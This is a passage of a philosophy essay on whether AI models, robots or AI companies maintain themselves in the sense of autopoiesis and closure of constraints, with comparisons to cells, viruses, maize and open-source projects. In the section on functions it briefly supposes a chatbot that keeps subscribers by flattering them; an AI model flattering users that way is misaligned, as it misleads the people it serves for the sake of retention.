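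But causing one's own repair is too weak a test of self-maintenance, since even a leaking roof causes its owner to call a roofer. The same fault in a desktop computer can lead its owner to repair it or replace it, depending on the owner's wishes and budget. The robot has a stronger claim than the desktop because it does more of the work, following a procedure that begins with a fault in its leg and ends with a working leg. It still needs a supplier to fill the order, and Schwitzgebel doesn't say who pays. Dependence on people doesn't by itself rule out self-maintenance, though, since many organisms depend on people too.

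Schwitzgebel also suggests that the self-maintaining system in the desktop might be the pattern of electrical activity, with the hardware as its environment. A running copy of a language model is also a pattern of activity on hardware. Such patterns can be very precarious. In ordinary computer memory, each bit is a small electric charge that soon leaks away, so a circuit has to keep reading and rewriting it. The circuit does this whatever the bits encode, so the pattern has no part in its own renewal.

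### Whether autopoiesis requires living matter

Schwitzgebel finds support in the text that introduced the concept of autopoiesis. Maturana and Varela wrote there that a machine's organization consists of the relations its components must generate and doesn't specify the components' properties. They meant this to cover autopoietic machines as well as others. If so, the definition doesn't require proteins or carbon, and something made of plastic and silicon could qualify.

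Maturana and Varela's remark allows any material whose parts can stand in the right relations, which for an autopoietic machine are relations of production. It doesn't settle whether plastic modules can produce one another. A robot would produce robot parts rather than cell parts, so it would never do exactly what a cell does, but both could still be producing themselves.

The leading critics don't claim that life must be carbon-based either. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, but he explicitly allows that life might not be carbon-based. Even the Kantian case against language models allows for non-biological organisms.

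In an ordinary computer, software is separate from hardware, and the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. Seth thinks that brains allow no such separation. A neuron sends signals and also keeps itself intact, and one study he cites suggests that some of its electrical spikes protect it from a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, a single spike can both send a signal and help maintain the cell. Seth says that what an autopoietic system is cannot be separated from what it does. He classes computers and factories, by contrast, as allopoietic.

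In Schwitzgebel's robot, computation and self-maintenance are distinct. The processor calculates where the light is, but this calculation does not repair the processor. An engineer could run the same program on another machine, even one with no robot attached. The robot uses its program to maintain itself, but the program would be the same if it controlled the restocking of a vending machine.

It isn't clear, though, that autopoiesis requires such a close connection. Maturana and Varela don't specify in their definition whether part of a self-producing system could be copied and run elsewhere. Seth also claims only that machines designed by people are *generally* not autopoietic. He thinks synthetic biology comes closest to an exception, but falls short because researchers have so far modified existing cells instead of making them from scratch. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary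 on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

Schwitzgebel tells readers to "think beyond desktop computers and language models stored in the cloud," so he and Seth disagree less about present machines than one might expect. In a later post, *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he argues that once people accept that aliens made of different stuff could be conscious, they must explain which differences matter. This is difficult for consciousness but easier for autopoiesis, because its definition already supplies the criterion, which is whether the system produces the parts that produce it.

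### Goals that a designer installs

Another objection is that even if the robot repairs itself, the repairs serve its engineer's purposes and not its own. The robot seeks light because an engineer connected a low battery reading to its legs, and it replaces cracked panels because an engineer decided that cracks were bad. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) ask how to design a system for which features of the world are significant from its own perspective, not only the designer's. They argue that a designer can't do this by putting values in from outside. The enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who co-wrote *Defining Agency*, has made a similar criticism of robots that must keep some internal quantity, such as battery charge, within set limits.

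This is a good objection to a thermostat but a weaker one to the robot. An engineer could program the robot to flee from light when its battery runs low, but the robot would then fall apart. The engineer chose how the robot responds to low charge, but once the magnets were in place, had no say in whether low charge would destroy it. What the robot needs to stay intact therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and its installed goal happens to match those needs. Natural selection matched the bacterium's swimming to its needs in a comparable way.

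The objection is stronger against the robot's standard for a good part. When a new leg arrives, the robot presumably checks it against a list of compatible parts. Suppose the list contains a mistake, and the robot rejects a sturdier leg that would have kept it going for longer. It has then met the designer's standard while acting against its own survival. Strictly speaking, the robot maintains its agreement with a specification. This will usually keep it in existence too, but it could follow a bad specification until it collapsed. The objection would be weaker against a robot that revised the list according to which parts had kept it running.

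The objection that the robot's goals are borrowed depends on the enactivists' later claim that organisms have standards of their own. *Living systems*, a critique of enactivism, describes the original theory of autopoiesis as strictly naturalistic. Under that theory the bacterium has no goals of its own either, so lacking them does not set the robot apart. The robot could therefore be autopoietic in the 1972 sense without being autonomous in the full enactive sense.

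### Closure and rule-governed procedures

*Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026), a history of the idea that living systems are closed, gives the most ambitious reply to the view that an artifact could maintain itself. It builds on the work of the biologist Robert Rosen, who started from a regress. An enzyme turns food into something a cell needs. Enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones, but that maker also wears out and needs its own maker. The regress stops only if the cell's own products do both the first job and the last. Rosen called this closure to efficient causation, after Aristotle's term for whatever brings about a change, such as the carpenter who makes a table. According to Rosen, a system is an organism if and only if it has this closure.

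Rosen's regress makes the objection about shipments more exact when applied to the robot. The robot's arm installs the new leg, and perhaps a second arm could replace the first. But a factory makes both arms, and other factories make that factory's tools, so the chain of makers leads out of the robot and doesn't return to it. Rubin and colleagues also warn that a system that looks closed at one level of description may not at another. The robot looks fairly closed when described as legs, panels and processors, but hardly closed at all when described as transistors and plastic.

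Rubin and colleagues go further, claiming that no rule-governed procedure can fully capture closure of this kind. They argue that fixed rules for moving from one state to the next leave out how the system produces the conditions for its own existence. Their claim doesn't rule out computer simulations of living things.

As part of their case, Rubin and colleagues dispute a model that Mossio and colleagues published in 2009, which seemed to show that Rosen's closure was computable after all. They object that calculations in the model count as legitimate even if they never finish. If every calculation had to finish, they argue, the model would run into the halting problem, Alan Turing's discovery that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They also think the model's equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme, but they call their conclusions provisional.

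The argument from the halting problem is not convincing. Turing's result rules out a single method that can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, but it doesn't stop an engineer from proving that a particular program will keep running. Computable programs can also run indefinitely. An operating system, for example, is supposed to run until somebody turns it off.

Even if the argument were sound, it wouldn't apply to Schwitzgebel's robot, because the robot isn't a program. Its controller follows rules, but its magnets, motors and solar panels are physical things that affect one another, as enzymes and membranes do. If a set of such things made and repaired one another, it would have closure even if one of them contained a computer. The argument would count against the claim that a *simulated* cell maintains itself. Schwitzgebel responds to that too, suggesting that one could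 act out a simulated autopoietic system on a tabletop, with small programmable robots in place of the particles.

Rubin and colleagues make a simpler and better argument about language models that doesn't depend on computability. It uses the idea of a constraint, a structure such as a blood vessel that channels a process without being used up by it. In an organism, constraints help to maintain one another, which theorists call closure of constraints. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that language models now have memory, tools and feedback from their surroundings, but argue that these loops "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". An agent that reads its notes, acts and writes new notes circulates information through chips and cables, but this does nothing to rebuild them. They describe language models as "computationally mediated heteronomy".

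### The robot's abilities in a data center

Most of what the robot does has some counterpart where companies run language models, but the model itself rarely does it.

| The robot | A language model in a data center | Does the model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks light when its charge is low | The operator buys electricity and keeps backup power | No |
| Falls apart without power | Running copies stop, but the weights survive on disk | True only of running copies |
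| Detects faulty parts | Monitoring software flags failing hardware | Only if staff give an agent the job |
| Runs on its remaining processors | Other software sends requests to working machines | No |
| Orders and fits new parts | Staff order them and technicians fit them | An agent could place the order |
| Rejects fakes | Staff check files, and models refuse some malicious prompts | Partly |
| Repairs its shell | Locks and access controls protect the building and the weights | No |
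| Might build near-duplicates | Staff copy the weights | No |

The closest match is the rejection of fakes, since a model can learn to recognize a prompt meant to trick it. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, so refusing one usually protects the users or the company rather than any part of the model. An agent with long-term memory is a somewhat better case, because it can protect something its later behavior depends on by refusing to save false instructions in its notes.

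The robot also monitors its charge without being asked. Even in an agent that runs all night, an outside program has to keep calling the model, which is dormant between calls, as Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Text to Life*. They add that researchers often consider self-sustainability, defined as managing one's own flow of matter and energy, out of reach for digital agents.

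AI systems may eventually be able to maintain themselves. If a company gave an agent control of a data center's purchasing, monitoring software and a few repair robots, the agent would detect faults, order parts and have them fitted, and so help to keep its own hardware running. Anyone who accepts Schwitzgebel's robot as minimally autopoietic should probably accept this arrangement too, whether or not the agent also earned the money for the parts. But the self-maintaining system would be the data center with the agent in it, and the model's weights would be one of its components.

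### Repairing what can be copied exactly

For the robot's leg, repair means getting a working leg again. For weights, it could mean a couple of different things.

Storage hardware sometimes fails and corrupts a file. Operators guard against this by keeping several copies and calculating a checksum, a short number that will almost certainly change if any part of the file does. When a copy fails the check, the storage system replaces it with a good one, restoring the original numbers exactly. Seth calls this sort of computation "immortal" because it can outlast any particular piece of hardware, and he notes that it takes constant error correction to keep the ones as ones and the zeros as zeros.

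Cells also copy from a template, so copying alone doesn't distinguish weights from living things. When one strand of a cell's DNA is damaged, enzymes can restore it using the other strand as a guide. But the cell built those enzymes from instructions in its DNA, so the DNA helps produce the enzymes that repair it. A model's weights don't help produce the storage system, which would protect a file of random numbers equally well.

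Exact copying also makes repair less vital to a model than to an organism. An organism that fails to repair a serious injury dies, but if one copy of a model's weights is damaged beyond repair, an operator can delete it and fetch another, and the model is no worse off. The robot's software is just as replaceable, since its owner could save the program and load it into a new body. The robot is therefore precarious only because of its body, and a language model has no body of its own.

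Repair could also mean correcting a model that behaves badly, for instance by retraining one that has started to flatter its users. This doesn't restore an earlier state, because retraining produces new weights. It also requires a standard of good behavior, which the exact values of the weights can't provide. Developers often round the weights to save memory, and the rounded file fails the original file's checksum even though the model's answers change little.

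## The view that the company, its users and the model maintain themselves together

A third view holds that an AI company, its customers and its models already form a single system that maintains itself. The people who train, run and pay for the models are all part of this system, so the upkeep is internal. On this view, others maintain a model only if the model is considered separately from the rest of the system. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that ran its own data center, where the self-maintaining system would be the data center and the model would be one of its parts.

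But a car also maintains itself if its boundary is drawn to include a mechanic and a garage full of parts. The view therefore needs a test that rules out some groupings. The most detailed one available comes from work in the philosophy of biology on closure of constraints.

### Closure of constraints

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, complain that the theory of autopoiesis leaves unclear exactly what is closed in a living thing. Without a precise account, almost any circular process might qualify as closed. They locate the closure in the organism's constraints.

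Suppose that a process turns A into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on this process at a time scale τ if it meets two conditions:

1. The process goes differently under C's influence than it would without it.
2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same while the process takes place at τ.

An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up because it is the same after the reaction as before. This is true only on the time scale of a whole reaction, since the enzyme changes briefly when it binds to another molecule and breaks down over a much longer period. The molecules that react are not constraints, because the reaction consumes them.

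Constraints eventually break down, so something has to repair or replace them. Constraint A *depends* on constraint B if B channels a process that produces the features A needs to function. Ribosomes build an enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. This uses up neither the ribosomes nor the strand, so the enzyme depends on both. The dependence is *direct* if no later process contributes to the same feature. An enzyme's final shape depends only indirectly on the messenger RNA because, in cells like ours, other proteins help shape it afterward.

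A set of constraints has closure, then, if:

1. each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other;
2. each constraint has at least one other that depends on it, directly or indirectly;
3. the set does not split into two sets that are each closed.

Montévil and Mossio call closure "overall" when a set meets only the first two conditions and "strict" when it also meets the third. They illustrate the idea with a diagram of five constraints. One helps maintain the others but is not maintained by them, and another is maintained but does not help maintain the rest. Only the remaining three form a closed system. The other two belong to its surroundings, however much they matter to it.

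The water cycle fails the test. Seawater becomes cloud, then rain, then a river that runs back to the sea, but each stage only turns into the next. The sun and the ground channel the flow, but they don't depend on the water to exist.

### An AI company as a closed circuit

People who think of an AI company as self-sustaining usually picture a circuit in which weights make a service possible, the service earns revenue, revenue pays for staff and computing, and staff and computing produce new weights. Described this way, the circuit looks more like the water cycle than like a cell. Revenue can't be a constraint, because the company spends it. A fair test of the circuit has to separate the flows (money, electricity, prompts, training data) from whatever channels them. The table shows one of several ways to do this.

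| Constraint | What it channels | What it depends on directly | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Prompts become answers | Technical operation, which trains them | Customer base |
| Customer base | Customers' money reaches the company | Weights, whose answers keep customers | Technical operation, indirectly |
| Administration | Money becomes salaries, chips and electricity | Technical operation, which runs its software | Technical operation |
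| Technical operation | Data and electricity become new weights | Administration, which hires staff and buys chips | Weights and administration |

The weights are the clearest case of a part that affects a process without being changed by it. Replacing them with random numbers would make the model produce gibberish, yet answering a prompt leaves them exactly as they were. Barandiaran and Almendros count this lack of change against the model, but an enzyme is also unchanged by the reaction it speeds up. Frozen weights are therefore a good candidate for part of an organism, though a poor one for a whole organism.

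"Customer base" in the table means subscriptions, contracts and habits of use. A monthly payment doesn't use up a subscription, and people tend to cancel if the answers get worse. The customers themselves make the circuit possible, but the company doesn't keep them alive, so they are like the constraint in the diagram that helps maintain the others but isn't maintained by them. The view that the company, its users and the model maintain themselves together is a little misleading, because the circuit maintains people's use of the product rather than the people themselves.

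The link from customers back to training is indirect, because their payments first go to hiring and purchasing, but the second condition allows indirect links. The link from administration to the technical operation is the weakest, because many companies buy their payroll software from someone else. For those companies, one would have to find another part, such as the recruiters, that directly maintains the administration.

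Montévil and Mossio also show that in a closed system, at least one constraint must take longer to produce than the process it channels takes to run, and at least one other must take less time. An AI company has both kinds of constraint. A model's weights take weeks or months to train but are used to answer a prompt in seconds, while a subscription that brings in money once a month depends on many answers that each take seconds.

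The four constraints also don't split into two closed sets. Administration and the technical operation could form a closed pair, but the weights and the customer base could not, because the weights don't depend directly on the customers or on themselves. Administration and the technical operation alone roughly resemble an AI start-up before it has a product, when investors supply all the money. At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors have continued to cover much of the cost long after the first products. To the extent that they would pay for the next training run even without the model's earnings, those earnings don't sustain the company, and the circuit is weaker than it appears in the table.

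An AI company therefore meets Montévil and Mossio's criterion on at least one reasonable description. But they wrote about organisms, and their examples of constraints wear out in a way that weights don't. A ten-year-old file of weights would answer prompts just as it did when new. It would lose customers only because rivals had released something better, so competition, rather than decay inside the circuit, creates the need to replace it.

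### A function, as a heart has one

Being part of a closed system would give the model something it otherwise lacks, which is a function in the biological sense. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, hold that a part has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The part contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization produces and maintains the part.
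3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

The heart pumps blood, which carries nutrients to the body's cells and removes their waste. The body in turn builds the heart and keeps it alive, along with many other organs that do other jobs. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's function, and it also helps explain why the heart still exists. The third condition rules out things like candle flames. A flame keeps itself going by vaporizing wax and drawing in oxygen, but its ingredients all combine into a single pattern, so they have no separate jobs.

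A model in commercial use seems to meet all three conditions. It brings in revenue that helps the company continue, the company trains and hosts it, and the company has many other parts. Its function would be, roughly, to give answers that keep customers paying.

This applies to a model in service, not to a file on a disk. Mossio and colleagues suggest that artifacts may differ from organs because an artifact, once made, doesn't need its maker's organization to keep existing. A copy of the weights on a stranger's computer fits that description, since it would survive the company's bankruptcy. The named version that customers can use is more like an organ, because it disappears when nobody hosts it.

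Mossio and colleagues also distinguish having a function from merely being useful. An animal needs oxygen and gravity but doesn't produce them, so they have no function in it. By this reasoning, Claude would have a function in Anthropic, which produces it, but would be merely useful to a law firm that pays to use it.

A part can have a function without being indispensable. Eyes have a function, but a person who goes blind finds other ways of getting around. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and carried on with other models, so a particular version is at most like an eye. For a company that sells little besides access to its models, having *some* model in service is closer to having a heart, which people can't live without.

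A function sets a standard for how well something works. A heart that pumps too weakly is malfunctioning, whatever a doctor prefers, because the body that maintains the heart needs the blood. In the same sense, a model that drives customers away is malfunctioning. This standard can conflict with the developer's own idea of good behavior. A chatbot that kept its subscribers by flattering them would be performing its function well, at least until the flattery led to lawsuits, even if everyone at the company thought flattery was a fault.

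But the standard belongs to the company, not the model. For Mossio and colleagues, norms come from the conditions under which the whole system can continue to exist, and here that system is the company. A heart has a function, but that doesn't make it autonomous. If the analogy holds, the company is the candidate for autonomy and the model is heteronomous, much as defenders of the heteronomy view say. The two views differ over whether the model is maintained by a collection of outsiders or by the rest of a larger system.

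Mossio and Bich (2014), who are among the philosophers who developed this theory, seem doubtful that a company could be a case of closure. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, they contrast organisms with artifacts such as knives, whose purpose comes from a designer or user and is not to keep the knife in existence. They think closure is "highly unlikely" outside biology, since anything complex enough to have it would presumably be alive or close to it. But they accept that if closure were found elsewhere, goals would exist there too, and they are open to the idea that ecosystems have closure. Since a company consists of living people and their equipment, it has more in common with an ecosystem than with a knife, so their doubts count less against a self-maintaining company than against a self-maintaining robot.

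### Where the company ends

Even if a company could form a closed set, it may not be the right unit. According to Montévil and Mossio, only the largest closed set counts. The heart and lungs, for example, maintain each other but are not a closed system of their own, because the body's other organs are part of the same network.

This rule may include far too much when applied to AI. AI companies need chips, and chipmakers need AI companies to buy them. Both need power stations, which need customers, and so on. The largest closed set might be most of the economy, which would make an AI company an organ of the economy too.

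The requirement of direct dependence limits how far a self-maintaining system can extend. Montévil and Mossio imagine a group of people in which some hunt and others cook. The members depend on one another, but the hunters contribute only indirectly to everyone's survival, because other processes must take place before the meat benefits anyone. The group therefore has overall closure but not strict closure, and it remains a set of separate organisms that benefit from cooperating. A chipmaker and an AI company seem to be related in the same way.

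If an AI company's parts are its employees, the company also splits into many smaller closed systems and so fails the third condition. Each engineer is an organism, and so is already a closed system. A salary helps to maintain an engineer's body only indirectly, by paying for food.

A defender can borrow an answer from Montévil and Mossio's treatment of cells, which are also closed systems inside a larger one. They argue that a single cell usually contributes too little to act as a constraint on the body, but many cells together form a blood vessel, which does act as one. The cell's closure is then nested within the body's, at a separate level. Similarly, a big company's engineering team outlasts the departure of almost any engineer, so one can treat the team as the part, as the table in effect does. This approach works less well for a small laboratory that would collapse if three people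 left.

The comparison with cells is limited, though, because an AI company may be precarious without most of its living parts being precarious in the same way. Liver cells die when the body dies, but engineers whose company fails usually find other jobs, and its customers usually carry on too.

Montévil and Mossio also propose a way of drawing boundaries by degree. If two cells depend on each other, a volume V can start inside the first and grow until it includes both. K(V) is the number of dependencies among constraints inside that volume. It rises quickly as V fills the first cell, stops rising once V passes the cell's edge, and rises again when V reaches the second cell. The plateau marks a boundary, even though the two cells together form one closed system.

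A similar count for an AI company would have to be based on teams, contracts and software rather than physical volume, because the company's models may run in other companies' buildings. It would probably show many dependencies among the people who build a model, the code they use and the weights they produce, and far fewer between any of these and an individual subscriber. If so, users are at the edge of the system at best.

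### Whether closure is too easy to find

Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, thinks the organizational account implies that some things have functions when they don't. *Against Organizational Functions* (Garson 2017) starts from an example by Christopher Boorse. A hose in a laboratory leaks a noxious gas, which knocks out any scientist who comes to seal the leak. The leak persists because it knocks out scientists, but nobody would say that knocking them out is its function.

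The requirement of differentiated parts may exclude the hose, which does only one thing. Garson's own example, panic disorder, is harder to exclude. A person with the disorder notices a harmless sensation, perhaps some dizziness during yoga, and takes it for a heart attack. The resulting panic makes them more watchful for odd sensations, which leads to more false alarms. It also makes them avoid yoga, so they never learn that the dizziness was harmless. The watchfulness, the false belief and the attacks each help keep the disorder going in a different way. Garson argues that they should therefore all have functions under the organizational account, but clinicians almost universally describe panic disorder as involving *dys*functions.

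Garson points out that defenders can't easily reply by limiting functions to parts that help an organism survive, because some of them want to attribute functions to the parts of ecosystems. They certainly couldn't give this reply about an AI company, since a company isn't an organism.

If Garson is right, a model doesn't have a function merely because it helps, through customers and payroll, to bring about its own upkeep. He prefers to base functions on past selection, which raises different questions about models. But he also says that the organizational theory might work as a theory of something else, such as autonomy or individuality. His objection therefore weakens the claim that the model has a function more than the claim that the company maintains itself, which is the claim this view depends on most.

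Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, answers Garson partly by disputing the details of the examples. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could keep colliding forever, but they wouldn't make or repair any balls, so this is a cycle without closure. One could add that the leak doesn't produce the hose either. Panic disorder is part of a larger system, the person, and only that system has closure. Within it, senses and nerves that signal danger when there is none are malfunctioning. These are good answers, but the one about panic disorder relies on the rule that only the largest closed set counts, which makes it harder to justify drawing the system's boundary at the company.

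Rider's main reply is that trading counterexamples is beside the point, because closure of constraints is a very general model, not a definition that has to classify every case correctly. Rider cites the biologist Richard Levins's argument that no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. For Rider, the right test is whether the model helps research. In one study of how breast tissue forms, for instance, researchers described five interacting layers of constraints and allowed cells to push on their neighbors, divide, move at random or die. An experimenter can then add or remove constraints to see what each contributes.

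This is a reasonable defense of the theory in biology, but it gives little support to the view about AI companies. If closure is a general model, it will fit many things, so showing that it fits a company isn't enough. We would also have to learn something new about AI companies from it. The main prediction of the circuit in the table is that a company that loses its customers and can't find other money will eventually stop training models, which we already knew without the theory. Rider adds that the theory is meant to describe how living things are really organized, and not just to offer a convenient picture. But if that is the aim, it matters again whether the theory puts panic attacks and companies in the same class as cells.

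### Whether a company can produce itself

Autopoiesis is a stricter condition than closure of constraints, because an autopoietic system must also produce its own components and its own boundary. Scholars have disagreed since the theory's early days about whether companies or societies can do this. The British management theorist Stafford Beer, who wrote a preface for *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, was certain that they can and listed firms among his examples.

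The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann built a theory of society on the idea that social systems produce their own components, most fully in *Social Systems* (1984). In his theory, these components are communications, which give rise to further communications. An organization consists of a particular kind of communication, the decision. A decision to train a larger model, for example, leads to decisions about chips, hiring and prices, which lead to more decisions. On this theory a company produces its own components, because nothing outside it can make its decisions.

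Luhmann treats a company as autopoietic, but he places people in its environment rather than among its components. The chips and weights would presumably go there too. His theory therefore gives little support to the view that the company, its users and the model form one self-maintaining system.

Both of the theory's inventors resisted this extension. Maturana held that the components of a society are living people, and that communications can't produce communications without people to make them. Varela thought the conditions of producing components and having a boundary in space made sense for cells but not for human institutions. This was one reason he introduced the wider notion of autonomy, which drops both conditions.

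Varela's position suits AI companies best. A company like Anthropic doesn't produce its engineers, whom other people raised and educated, and it buys or rents its chips. The weights and the code are nearly the only major components it makes. Its boundary is set mostly by contracts and company law, which courts and legislatures maintain. The company therefore falls well short of autopoiesis, but it could still be autonomous in Varela's wider sense. Closure of constraints is one way to define that sense precisely.

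### Evidence from open-source software

Nearly all of this debate is about definitions, but one study has tried to measure something like closure in systems made of people and software. In *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, Gosme (2025) analyzed 11,042 months of history from 50 open-source software projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and PostgreSQL. The sample includes some declining or abandoned projects for comparison.

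Gosme measured how well each project's structure survives while people keep changing it. For a set of files that developers changed, the score Γ (gamma) is the share of those files that still exist later, multiplied by the share of the original lines that remain in them. A moved file counts as 0.8 and a deleted one as zero. Γ averages 0.32 in the early, exploratory state and 0.81 in the mature one, and the transition between them typically takes about a month.

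For the main result, Gosme examined whether activity shapes structure or structure shapes activity, using a statistical test named after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values help to predict the other's future beyond what the other's own past predicts. In young projects, developers' activity predicted structure better than the reverse. The ratio between the two effects, which would be 1 if they predicted each other equally well, was about 0.7 in young projects and 0.94 in mature ones.

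A body of code can constrain the people who work on it. New code has to fit the existing interfaces or it won't compile, and changes that break old features fail automated tests. Gosme interprets the architecture of a mature project as doing some of the work that managers do in a company.

Gosme also tried to predict which projects would survive another year, measuring accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen survivor gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. A project's age was no better than guessing, at 0.47, while its level of activity reached 0.81 and activity multiplied by Γ reached 0.88. Including Γ helped because it identified projects that looked busy while their structure was deteriorating, which Gosme calls "structural zombies".

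If this holds up, it gives some support to the idea that people and software can become a single system whose parts constrain each other. It falls far short of showing closure, as Gosme says. A Granger test shows whether one thing helps to predict another, not whether it produces it. A river's course helps to predict where the water will flow, and the flow helps to predict how the course will change, but the river doesn't maintain itself the way a cell does. Gosme argues that symmetry is necessary for closure, so asymmetric systems can be ruled out. Even that is doubtful, because two things can depend on each other completely while one is much easier to predict from the other.

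The result also depends on where one divides a project's history into an early and a mature phase. The shift toward symmetry appears with the division at 20%, 33% or 50%, but weakens or reverses at 25% and 40%. Gosme takes this as a sign that projects mature in bursts. A simpler explanation is that the effect is partly noise, since it's hard to see why a real change would show up at 20% and 33% but not at 25%.

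Several figures differ between parts of the paper. The early ratio is 0.71 in the abstract and 0.65 in the results. The share of projects that slipped back after reaching maturity is 36% in one place and 41% in another, and a key p-value appears as both 0.0126 and 0.00126. None of these differences would reverse a conclusion, but they are a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the analysis.

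The study also didn't test proprietary software. Open-source projects publish every change, which made the measurements possible, whereas AI companies keep most of their code and training records private. Many open-source projects also don't charge for their software, so the study can't show whether revenue lets a company that does charge, its users and its product maintain themselves together.

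## Whether being kept alive by others rules out self-maintenance

The argument that AI models are heteronomous starts from the fact that people train, host and repair them. But people also keep hospital patients and houseplants alive, and nobody concludes from this that a houseplant is a machine. Every animal lives on other organisms, and some species can't survive without one particular partner species. If depending on others were enough to make something heteronomous, there would be almost nothing autonomous to contrast models with. Defenders of the argument therefore have to say which kind of dependence makes something heteronomous.

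### Five things that others keep going

Barandiaran and Almendros use the example of a hospital patient to make a point about action. A nurse's care serves the patient's needs, but receiving it isn't something the patient does, because the patient isn't its source. That leaves open whether the patient is self-maintaining. Suppose the patient is unconscious, with a ventilator supplying air and a tube supplying food. The hospital then secures nearly everything in the patient's surroundings, but it doesn't make the patient's parts. The patient's cells still build their own proteins and membranes, which no doctor could do for them. The hospital also doesn't control whether the patient reproduces, and a patient doesn't need to have children to be alive.

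Maize needs people to sow it, but its wild ancestor, a Mexican grass called teosinte, sows itself. Teosinte's kernels drop off the plant, and because they have hard cases, they can pass unharmed through an animal and end up somewhere new. Hake and Ross-Ibarra (2015), in *Genetic, evolutionary and plant breeding insights from the domestication of maize*, describe how nine thousand years of farming softened the case and left the kernels held too tightly on the cob to sow themselves. Wind still carries maize pollen, but seed producers often control which plants it fertilizes. They plant two inbred strains in alternate rows and remove the tassels, which make the pollen, from one strain so that all its kernels are hybrids. Farmers also look after the soil and keep down the weeds. Yet the plant makes its own leaves, roots and kernels.

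Buchnera is a bacterium that lives inside special cells of aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap. The sap is short of some essential amino acids, which Buchnera makes for the aphid. Aphid mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring. The partnership is more than 100 million years old, and neither partner can now reproduce without the other, as Nikoh and Nakabachi report in *Aphids acquired symbiotic genes via lateral gene transfer* (2009).

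The aphid also seems to supply some of Buchnera's parts. Buchnera has no genes for making phospholipids, the fatty molecules that form membranes. According to *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (2001), it must either make them with enzymes from the aphid or use the aphid's own phospholipids. Buchnera has a cell wall but lacks the gene for an enzyme that recycles the wall's material. Aphids have that gene, which their ancestors picked up from a different bacterium. It is about twelve times as active in the cells that house Buchnera as in the whole body, and Nikoh and Nakabachi infer that the aphid uses it to help maintain Buchnera. But Buchnera still does a great deal for itself. Even a strain with only 362 protein-coding genes has kept the complete machinery for copying its DNA, according to *The frontier between cell and organelle*.

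A virus makes far less of itself. Most viruses have only a few genes, which help copy the virus and build its protein coat. They have no ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, so they must use a host cell's, as the microbiologist Takuro Nakayama explains in Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025). The host provides the surroundings, raw materials and machinery, but the virus's genes determine what the machinery builds.

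Some biologists therefore treat the whole infected cell as the living form of the virus, which *Metabolic arsenal of giant viruses* describes as a "virocell". People who think the company and the model maintain themselves together might like to compare the pair to an infected cell. But an infected cell produces virus particles, often until it bursts, so it is an odd example of something that maintains itself.

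It is harder to say whether a heart maintains itself. Its cells build their own proteins from nutrients in the blood, and the heart pumps that blood to itself. But other organs add the oxygen and food to the blood. The body also grew the heart, and a new heart develops only as part of a new body. Kant describes an organ as a part that exists by means of the other parts and for their sake.

### Supplies, reproduction and parts

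These cases involve three kinds of dependence: for supplies, for reproduction, and for the making of one's own parts.

Dependence for supplies can't rule out self-maintenance, or nothing would maintain itself. Schwitzgebel makes this point about the vitamins that people order online. The psychologist Jean Piaget gave a more exact version, in a scheme that Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, use to explain how an organism can be open and closed at once:

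(A × A′) → (B × B′) → (C × C′) → … → (Z × Z′) → (A × A′)

A, B and C are elements of the organism, and A′, B′ and C′ are the outside supplies that each one needs. Every step takes in a supply, but the chain of elements leads back to A, so the organism keeps remaking it. If a hospital delivered all the supplies to a patient's bedside, the patient's body would still carry out the cycle, just as it would if they came from a farmer or the weather.

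Reproduction is also different from self-maintenance. A lineage needs reproduction to continue, but its members can maintain themselves without it. Many root and tuber crops have lost the ability to reproduce sexually, according to *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture*, but the plants still grow. Mules are nearly always sterile, but they digest food and heal from cuts as well as horses do.

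The remaining kind of dependence, relying on others to make one's parts, is the one that the enactive claim needs. If a system neither makes nor restores any of its parts, its own activity doesn't keep it in existence. The patient, the maize plant and Buchnera all make their own parts, though Buchnera gets some help, and the virus doesn't. The heart largely makes its own parts too, which suggests that doing so isn't enough to be a separate autonomous system. Something can make its own parts while belonging to a larger closed system, as theorists of closure of constraints would say of an organ.

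Bich and Arnellos distinguish two conditions, one stricter than the other, that people often confuse. In their terms, a system has *organizational* closure if processes within it produce all of its parts, while *operational* closure requires only that the results of the system's activity remain within it, wherever its parts come from. In a nervous system, for example, the firing of some neurons makes others fire but doesn't produce neurons.

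Barandiaran and Almendros take an intermediate position, that an individual "self-produces or at least self-sustains". They can't consistently require full self-production, because they think a network of habits can be an individual, and habits don't build the bodies they depend on. So the most defensible version of the claim that models are heteronomous is that a model's activity neither makes the model's parts nor sustains the processes that make up the model.

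Di Paolo defines processes as precarious if they would run down without the rest of the system "in an otherwise equivalent physical situation". To test whether a system sustains a process, one can therefore stop the rest of the system, leave the surroundings unchanged, and see whether the process runs down. If someone blocked Buchnera's ribosomes but left the aphid healthy, the bacterium would stop replacing its worn-out proteins and eventually fall apart despite the aphid's care.

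### Where a model version and a product line belong

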